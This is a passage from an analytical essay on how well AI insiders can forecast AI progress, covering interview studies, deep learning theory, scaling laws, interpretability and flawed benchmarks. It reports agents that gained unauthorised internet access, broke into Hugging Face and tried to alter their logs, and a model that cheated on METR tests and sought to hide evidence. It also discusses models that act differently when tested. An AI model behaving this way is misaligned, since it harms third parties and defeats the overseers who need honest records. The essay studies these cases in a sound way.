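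The split only roughly followed employers. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, because much of it is trying different settings for a model and keeping what works. A doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the field, partly because even people can't recognise such ideas in advance.

Insiders often appealed to experience. A former frontier researcher said that people inside the laboratories remember how weak the systems were two and four years earlier, as well as the arguments for an imminent slowdown that "just turned out to be false". This is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim that progress has stalled, but a weaker reason to think it never will. Outsiders also saw those predictions fail, but later and without using each new model at work.

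Academics described a culture of scepticism that grew out of decades of broken promises about AI. A professor said that researchers who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Doubts that come from fear of ridicule should count for little, because that fear has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Belief inside the laboratories calls for the same caution, since participants said that leaders encourage staff to discuss these scenarios and that strong believers are more likely to join.

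One frontier researcher expected the length of task that AI can complete to keep doubling every four months, and thought that perhaps five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. Five doublings take 20 months, which would put the 40-hour mark in spring 2027. The numbers came from METR's public measurements, so anyone could have made the same argument, though the researcher may also have known confidential facts that supported the forecast.

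Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, six thought it would depend on the circumstances and four expected public release. The abstract gives a higher figure for secrecy, 17 of 25, which this breakdown doesn't explain. The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would also help competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned scarce computing power, and one suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The main argument for release was that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. Buck also expects a company that is well ahead of its rivals to delay releases. If these predictions of secrecy are right, insiders' current lead of a few months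 over the public could grow just as AI research speeds up, giving outsiders much more reason to listen to employees.

The reasons participants gave are more useful than the study's numbers. Only 14% of those invited took part. Ten participants came through personal networks and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Seven came from searches for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", so they had given the subject unusual attention. The lead author devised the categories alone, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the interviews the same way. For the charts, including the one on the path to automation, Field and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude classify each transcript. The study included only seven current frontier researchers, so moving two of them to another category would noticeably change the results.

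### Are the people closest to a technology less certain about it?

Donald MacKenzie, who co-wrote the study of nuclear weapons designers, had earlier written a history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He found that engineers who worked on guidance systems had some doubts about the missiles' accuracy because they knew the assumptions behind the official figures. Officials who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures had fewer doubts. Critics of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons had the most. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the engineering work dips in the middle.

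If AI fits this pattern, the people who test a model should be more cautious about it than the executives who promote it. OpenAI provided an example of this contrast in September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he closed a briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In their paper, Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, noted that GPT-6 still failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers could complete. The two statements are compatible under a loose definition of AGI, but someone who read only Brockman's would get a misleading impression of what the model could do.

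The interviews fit the pattern less well. Academics were sceptical, as MacKenzie's graph would suggest, but the current frontier researchers were the most confident that the path was clear. One explanation is that they also use the AI they build. They write code with these models every day and may share the enthusiasm of other committed users. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found a similar overlap among climate modellers in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005). She argued that people who build climate models can be less alert to the models' flaws than other atmospheric scientists, and that each modeller also depends on components that others have built. Similarly, an engineer in post-training at an AI laboratory works with a pretrained model that another team produced.

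MacKenzie's pattern is a better guide to claims about existing models than to forecasts of automated AI research. The missiles he studied already had some degree of accuracy, and their engineers knew how shaky the evidence for it was. Nobody has yet automated the whole of AI research, so nobody has that sort of close knowledge of how it would go. But when a tester and an enthusiastic executive disagree about what a current model can do, his work is a reason to take the tester's doubts seriously.

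### When full access was not enough

In April 2026, Anthropic had to work out why Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than the company's past trend would suggest. The jump could have been the first sign that AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic concluded that the extra gains had other causes and that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, but it held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its formal tests were no longer much help, so it relied on noisy trends and on staff reports that it called "inherently subjective". It also admitted finding oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. Even with access to the training records, the model and the people who built it, Anthropic had to make a judgement call about something that had already happened.

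OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to cybersecurity tests, and each agent was supposed to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents communicated with one another, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July 2026. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

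OpenAI had the agents' records, but its staff evidently hadn't recognised the attack in them. When 1,200 agents are working, people can read only a small part of the output, so they need tools that pick out what matters. OpenAI responded by pausing its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By the time it released Astra, the company had begun monitoring every complete run during internal development and use, according to *Safety overview* (2026).

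The effects reached beyond OpenAI. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's staff had private evidence about their own models throughout this period, but the company changed its assessment partly because of news that any outsider could read.

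## Can people build systems they cannot explain, and does that matter for forecasting?

Builders can record everything that happens inside a neural network and still not know why it works. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can log every weight and every error during training. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, is still hard to explain because so many parts interact. An outsider may reasonably wonder how much to trust forecasts about systems that the forecasters can't explain.

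### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for earlier work with Ben Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience, Synced (2017) reported. He complained that researchers had collected many tricks that worked but that nobody could explain. One was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht wrote that they admired the method but did not understand it. They also mentioned software reports in which adding the same numbers in a different order had made training reach a very different solution.

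Rahimi and Recht wanted controlled experiments more than theorems. One of their own examples showed the need for such experiments, because even specialists had mistaken a software bug for a property of the method. Rahimi had presented a failed training run as evidence that the standard training algorithm was unstable. A colleague then traced the failure to a rounding change that had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

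LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared the complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot", the physicist who later worked out the limits of heat engines. LeCun also blamed the demand for theory for the years when neural networks made little progress. Nobody could prove that training one would lead to a good solution, so most researchers preferred methods that came with proofs, although experiments had shown that the networks worked.

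If LeCun's history is right, researchers who trusted experiments made a better forecast about neural networks than those who trusted theory. He won that dispute, so his account may be unfair to the losing side. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a teacher of cryptography, makes a less comforting comparison, with cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it mathematical foundations. Codes from that period also worked in practice until someone broke them, and users couldn't tell from a code's past success how long it would last.

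### Networks that memorised random labels

Recht had already helped run an experiment that exposed a gap in the textbooks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2016) studied generalisation, which is how well a network handles examples it did not see in training. They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They first used the correct labels, then trained the same network on a copy of the data in which every training photograph had a random label.

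| Labels | Regularisation | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | On | 100% | 89.05% |
| Correct | Off | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | Off | 100% | 9.78% |

Because the labels were random, the network had no pattern to learn and did no better than chance on new photographs. It still memorised every training label, and Zhang and colleagues didn't have to change any settings. On ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, a network memorised 95.2% of about a million random labels.

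The textbook account can't explain both results. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that classical theory guarantees a small gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data when the model can represent only a limited range of patterns. A model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit noise, so a good fit to the training data is no evidence that it has found a real pattern.

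With regularisation off, the gap was about 14 percentage points for the correct labels and 90 for the random ones. The network and the training algorithm were the same in both cases. A guarantee that depends only on those two things has to hold in both cases, so it must allow for a gap of 90 points. It therefore can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with the correct labels.

Switching off regularisation, which means techniques that discourage a model from fitting noise, such as penalising large weights, lowered the network's accuracy on new photographs by only about three points. Regularisation was the obvious way to defend the textbook explanation, but something else accounted for most of that accuracy.

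### What theory has offered since

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that the explanation had existed for decades in a less familiar branch of theory. Its simplest example is a curve with many adjustable terms and a penalty that grows with each higher term. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are noise, the curve can still bend to pass through every point. A model can therefore be very flexible and still be biased toward simple patterns where they exist.

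The mathematical version measures simplicity by how far the trained network can be compressed. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of bits it takes to describe the network in a code chosen beforehand. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. Suppose a network fits all of them and compresses to 8,000 bits, and set $\delta$ at 5%. The formula then limits its error on new photographs to about 24%. A network that has memorised random labels can't compress nearly as far. Each label is one of ten equally likely choices and takes about 3.3 bits, which comes to some 166,000 bits for the whole set. The formula then gives a limit of 107%, which is no limit at all.

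This theory distinguishes the two cases that the textbooks could not. It also works on real networks, at least small ones. Wilson cites a calculation showing, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think an important step is still missing. A pattern with a short description in one code may have a long one in another, so the guarantee is tight only if real data happen to be simple in the code the researcher picked. Wilson points to evidence that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards compressible patterns. That would explain why the networks succeed, but it is an empirical observation and does not follow from the theorem. Wilson doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he considers it an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased towards simple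 solutions.

A bigger limitation for forecasters is that the theorem assumes new examples come from the same source as the training examples, and researchers can apply it only once they have a trained network to compress. It can help them predict how a network will handle new photographs of cats and trucks, but not how a chatbot will act in a situation unlike anything in its training.

Simon and 13 colleagues expect a broader theory to emerge, a "learning mechanics" that predicts how networks develop during training. Some of the work is already useful, such as rules for carrying settings over from small models to large ones. But they call current understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little role in daily practice. The theory they expect would mainly describe coarse averages, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. It could make forecasts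 of a model's overall error more reliable without showing whether the model will mislead its testers.

### From lower error to new abilities

Scaling laws are the best-known regularity of this averaged kind. In the formula $L(C)=E+aC^{-b}$, only the part of the error above the floor $E$ can shrink as computing power $C$ grows. If the exponent $b$ is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies that reducible part by

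$$10^{-0.05}\approx 0.89,$$

a cut of about 11%. Halving it would take $2^{1/0.05}=2^{20}$, or about a million times the computing power.

These returns look poor, but computing power has grown very quickly. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) to estimate that effective computing power grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate the reducible error would fall by 11% in one year and, if the growth continues and the same curve holds throughout, by 68% in ten. Genewein and colleagues warn that scaling laws have predicted well over a limited range and that simple ones sometimes break down.

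The curve also doesn't show what a model with 11% less reducible error will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities". On some tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, small models did no better than chance, but performance rose sharply once models passed a certain size. If abilities really appear this way, people can't predict them from a smooth error curve.

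Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of the scoring, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents alongside the original claim. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the score is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
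|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column improves steadily and could have served as a warning, but a tester who sees only the right-hand column will think the ability arrived abruptly.

The dispute has continued since then. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a later analysis in which the jumps remained even with smoother scores. It also covers work by Sun and Wang, who compared 1,186 models on six common benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But a benchmark such as MMLU averages scores across dozens of subjects, so a jump in one skill could disappear in the average.

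Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained models repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that set chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On some tasks, models of the same size split into two groups, one that mastered the task and one that didn't. The share of successful runs changed smoothly with size. If that share is 20% at one size and 60% at the next, a company that trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden new ability.

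Zhao and colleagues studied tasks such as grammar and multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may not hold for the largest models. If it does, frontier laboratories would have difficulty detecting it, because full-scale training runs are too expensive to repeat 20 times with different seeds. Even a laboratory's own staff would see only one outcome.

Researchers on every side of this dispute were studying abilities they already had tests for. Schaeffer's remedy, a smoother score, works only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure. Dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive or to ignore instructions, are even harder to measure, because a model may show them only in situations the testers didn't create.

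### Looking inside a model

If theory can't predict a model's dispositions, researchers may be able to find them by examining the trained network. In interpretability research, they try to work out what the parts of a network do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI works, and are right to be. By then Anthropic had found more than 30 million features (patterns of activity that match concepts) in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model.

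*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The traced pathways showed that this explanation was wrong. But the tracing method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

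In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". He compares interpretability to neuroscience, which has explained many small mechanisms without fully describing what the brain does. He writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that these results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

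OpenAI has relied mainly on a different method, which is to read the chain of thought that a model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish the content of this reasoning, so that training does not directly encourage the model to hide anything. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at controlling their reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

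This admission deserves considerable weight because it concerns present systems, which OpenAI's staff can examine directly, and because it is awkward for a company that sells them. But Pachocki also uses it to argue for caution, so it isn't entirely against his interests.

### Forecasting without an explanation

People can often predict what they can't explain. Kepler's laws predicted the positions of the planets long before Newton explained those laws with gravity, and Simon and colleagues class scaling laws with Kepler's as simple empirical laws. A builder who extends a well-tested curve by one more model generation doesn't need to know why the curve has its shape. Several laboratories invested heavily in scaling on this basis.

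Curves like these fail when the mechanism behind them changes, and machine learning has its own example, called double descent. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data may first fall and then rise, as textbooks predict. The error peaks when the network is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Beyond that size it can fall again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Wilson's explanation is that a larger network can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and training tends to find a simpler one. Anyone who extended the rising part of the curve would have advised against the large networks that later succeeded. Physicists had described the effect by 1989, but most machine learning researchers overlooked it for three decades.

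Theory can also reveal a limit that past progress doesn't show. Carnot showed in 1824 that a heat engine's efficiency can't exceed $1-T_c/T_h$, where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the temperatures, measured from absolute zero, at which the engine takes in and gives off heat. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is about 16%. An engineer in Watt's day who extended the trend in efficiency would eventually have predicted an impossible engine. Deep learning has no equivalent result that limits a model's abilities. The floor $E$ in a scaling law comes from fitting a curve to past runs, and nobody knows how to work out from it what a model will never be able to do.

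A new method can also produce gains that the old curve does not cover. Pachocki says OpenAI became confident that it could scale up reasoning models when it saw results in mid-2023. A forecaster who followed only pretraining error would have missed this source of progress, even if the curve predicted that error accurately.

Pachocki now strongly expects that progress could continue at its recent speed until AI is improving itself. He bases this partly on internal results that outsiders can't check. The forecast mostly extends a trend, so his lack of a theory is no reason to dismiss it. But he also writes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. A trend in test scores may therefore exaggerate progress in research judgement, which AI would need in order to take over its own development.

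### Confident reassurance and confident doom

People who predict how future systems will behave usually have no such trend to extend. For example, some claim that a superhuman system built with current methods would almost certainly turn against people. To support that claim, they have to predict how the goals a system acquires in training will carry over to circumstances unlike training. Pachocki calls this kind of generalisation the fundamental challenge in aligning AI with human values, and says nobody has a satisfactory theory of it. People who promise that careful training will keep future systems friendly need such a theory too.

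According to Pachocki, the agents that broke into Hugging Face kept to one limit by not trying to manipulate people into helping them, but they took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Neither someone convinced that safety training works nor someone who thought it was superficial would have expected this combination.

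The field's limited understanding of deep learning doesn't imply a 50% chance of catastrophe, or any other particular number. Tests of existing models and arguments about incentives and competition still provide evidence. But an estimate close to 0% or 100% needs strong support, and builders can't base that support on an understanding the field doesn't have.

Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. To support this, he only has to show that developers can't yet rule out serious harm. LeCun isn't worried about extinction at all, and that position needs much more support. He argued in 2017 that engineers can build useful machines before anyone understands them. This is a good defence of the engineers, but it doesn't show that the machines are safe.

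## Does benchmark research prepare people to reason about worst cases?

Most machine learning researchers learn to do research by raising scores on benchmarks, which usually measure how well a system does on average. Catastrophic risk depends on the worst failure a system could have, even if it happens only once. A researcher can become very good at raising scores without ever practising worst-case reasoning, which means asking how bad that failure could be.

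### How machine learning came to run on scores

An official report in 1966 led American agencies to cut funding for machine translation, and critics in the 1960s also accused speech recognition researchers of fooling themselves with impressive demonstrations. When the defence research agency DARPA began paying for language technology research again in the 1980s, it required teams to submit their systems to a neutral test on shared data.

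The computational linguist Mark Liberman named this arrangement the common task framework. The organisers publish training data that includes the right answer for every example. Competing teams use it to train a rule for predicting the answers. A referee then runs every team's rule on hidden data and automatically reports a score. In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician Donoho (2017) calls this the "crucial but unappreciated" method behind the success of predictive modelling.

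Liberman found that error rates in these contests tended to fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements. At 10% a year, an error rate of 20% drops to about 7% in a decade. A misleading demonstration couldn't win, and a newcomer with a better method could beat a famous laboratory. Researchers also learned to measure, compare and improve average performance as a routine. A researcher who suspected that a system might fail disastrously in some rare situation gained little by looking for that failure, because one more error in a large test hardly changes the score.

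In symbols, a benchmark estimates the expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(x)],$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the harm or error when the system receives input $x$, and $D$ is the mix of inputs in the test. Worst-case reasoning is about

$$\max_{x\in A}\ell(x),$$

the largest loss over $A$, the set of all inputs the system might be given.

Average loss and worst-case loss can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose one office assistant mishandles 2% of requests at a cost of $10 each, an average loss of 20 cents per request. Another mishandles only 1% at the same cost, but one request in a million leads it to do $50,000 of damage. The second assistant has the lower average loss, 15 cents, but its worst failure costs 5,000 times as much. A test with 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss that failure and make the second assistant look even better.

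In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the example of a toll bridge. A cautious forecast of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designs for ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. Similarly, an AI developer who predicts modest effects from AI may be forecasting cautiously, but it would be reckless to decide how strong safeguards should be based on that forecast.

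### What 1,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent tests in a row. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing them all is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about 0.3% of uses. Over ten million uses, that still allows about 30,000 failures.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
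|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true number may be zero, but the tests can't establish that. 30,000 failures would hardly matter for a spelling checker, but even the bottom row may not be good enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe, and few laboratories could run 30 million realistic tests.

The calculation also assumes that real uses resemble the tests and that each use is an independent random draw. Attackers violate both assumptions. If one request in a million triggers a failure, a tester who tries 1,000 random requests has a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker who finds one after weeks of searching can send it repeatedly or post it online. The failure rate then depends on how many people want to make the system fail.

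A system that behaves differently under test also breaks the assumption. A model might recognise 99% of tests and always behave well in them, but misbehave 5% of the time when it detects no test. Testers would see failures in only 0.05% of tests, and would have a 61% chance of seeing none in 1,000 attempts. If they saw none, they would report an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, but ten million real uses would produce about 500,000 failures. This could happen without any hidden plan if training in artificial environments taught the model habits that it drops elsewhere.

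Real use can differ from testing even without an attacker or a model that recognises tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on a problem for a long time. The staff saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's standard pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI blamed the model's persistence, which gave the model more opportunities for unwanted actions. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 5,000 steps.

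### The security mindset

Security engineers routinely reason about worst cases, because their opponents choose the inputs. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described their habit of thought in *The Security Mindset* (2008), using a toy ant farm as an example. The box contained a card that buyers posted to the manufacturer to get their ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that a company would post ants at all, but Schneier was more interested that it would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. He thought this way of looking at the world was much harder to teach than a technical subject.

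Machine learning researchers learned a similar lesson from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine published defences against altered images. Seven worked mainly by making harmful alterations hard for standard attacks to find, but left the network vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks that defeated six of those defences completely and one partly. The defences' inventors had effectively treated the existing attacks as a benchmark. But the people who exposed the mistake were also machine learning and security researchers, so the episode is evidence against a method of testing more than against builders as a group.

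### Steinhardt's two approaches

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described two approaches to AI safety, engineering and philosophy, in his 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*. People who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and expect some of those problems to grow. Those who take the philosophy approach consider very advanced systems directly, using thought experiments about things no current system can do. Steinhardt had leaned towards engineering, but he came to believe that most of his colleagues underrated the philosophy approach and that the people who took it underrated data.

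Steinhardt based his argument for philosophy on a premise that engineers could accept, that increases in scale can cause qualitative changes. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he calls this "emergence" and gives the example of uranium. A small amount does nothing special, but enough of it packed together starts a nuclear reaction. If machine learning has often changed in this way, its history is a reason to expect surprises that current systems don't reveal. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) therefore proposed using thought experiments as a reference point alongside current systems and human beings. He guessed that people in machine learning normally base predictions on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and suggested something closer to an even split.

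One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden change came from the engineering side, and asked for a case where philosophers had predicted better. Steinhardt replied that he thought the approaches had different strengths. *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, an essay he wrote that year, now partly answers the request. It discusses a model that behaves well in training because it can tell it is being trained, then behaves differently once in use. Testers have since seen models reason about whether they are being tested, which is one part of that scenario, but this doesn't establish that any model is following such a strategy.

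Steinhardt also argued, in *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far* (2022), that experiments can reveal facts that still hold after large changes in technology. Researchers first described adversarial examples in 2013, in small image classifiers. Networks became much larger and changed in many other ways over the following years, yet as far as Steinhardt knew, all of them remained vulnerable, and training on altered inputs was still the main partial remedy. Builders' experiments can therefore inform long-range judgements if they uncover a persistent weakness, even when the benchmark scores from the same period are obsolete.

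Thought experiments are harder to correct. The largest loss over $A$ depends entirely on which situations someone includes in $A$. If $A$ includes every imaginable situation, almost any powerful technology has an appalling worst case, and the exercise doesn't help rank dangers. A worst case also comes without a probability, so someone skilled at inventing disasters may come to think them likely, just as a benchmark researcher may come to think that rare failures don't matter. The thought experiment about test behaviour became more useful once testers could look for signs of that behaviour in real models.

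### When the scores themselves misled

Two programming benchmarks misled benchmark specialists in 2026 about average performance, which they should at least be good at measuring. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software. A model has to repair a fault without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after paying software engineers to examine 1,699 candidate problems, with three people checking each one.

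OpenAI stopped reporting the scores in February 2026, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. These faulty problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a model with no knowledge of the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

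Some models had already learned answers to benchmark problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them referred to details from the software's release notes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce another problem's wording and official fix when given only its reference number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

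OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. The best score on the test's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the problems broken, while human engineers counted 249. An independent audit described in a forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

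The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 problems. If the engineers were right, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs. In others, a model could have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Yet even if the broken problems explain as much of the improvement as possible, at least 23 of the 57 percentage points came from sound ones. Some of those gains may also reflect copied answers, but the audit gives no reason to think that models didn't get better at programming.

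OpenAI's engineers found most of these faults by examining individual failures, as a security engineer would, but only after the company had used the first test for a year and a half and recommended the second to everyone else. An outsider who had read the audits would have had better grounds for judging a published score than a builder who had only seen scores rise.

### One model, three time horizons

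Models can also exploit weaknesses in a test while they take it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

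METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. In another, it used a program hidden in its draft answers to reveal the secret tests. METR got three very different results depending on how it scored such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
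|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of the three figures robust, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, so a forecaster who started from the wrong figure would misjudge the date of any later milestone by at least that much.

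Benchmark research normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer who wants to know how much software work a model can do. But finding a hole in a testing environment is itself a dangerous ability, so no single score can serve both that employer and someone worried about a model escaping its controls.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable judgement about one model, but because it relies partly on the trend, it is not fresh evidence that the trend has continued.

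METR's reading of the model's misconduct is a good example of worst-case reasoning. OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. But METR also saw the model reason about its test environment, and it warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults, which would count as an improvement on an ordinary benchmark, might be more worrying because it might have learned to avoid detection.

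OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Builders who look for the worst

Many builders do study worst cases. In robustness research, they write the search for harmful inputs into the training itself. Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 that developers should choose a network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

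$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\right],$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ an alteration no larger than $\epsilon$. For each training photograph, the computer searches for the small alteration that does the most damage, then adjusts the network to resist it.

| Network, tested on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
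|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Training against altered photographs | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The ordinary network would score higher on a standard benchmark, but it is almost useless against an attacker. The other network is much safer, though it still fails more than half the time. The formula is also a limited model of worst-case reasoning because it still averages over photographs. In addition, the researchers decided in advance how large an alteration could be, and an attacker may choose something they left out.

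Red-teaming, in which people or AI systems deliberately try to make a system fail, puts fewer limits on the search for failures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now has its strongest models try to reach the live internet and escape their sealed environments. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in showed that it shouldn't rely on those environments alone. Outside testers can still find what a company's own staff missed. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system after the company had tightened its controls, Singh reported in October in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

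### Safety cases

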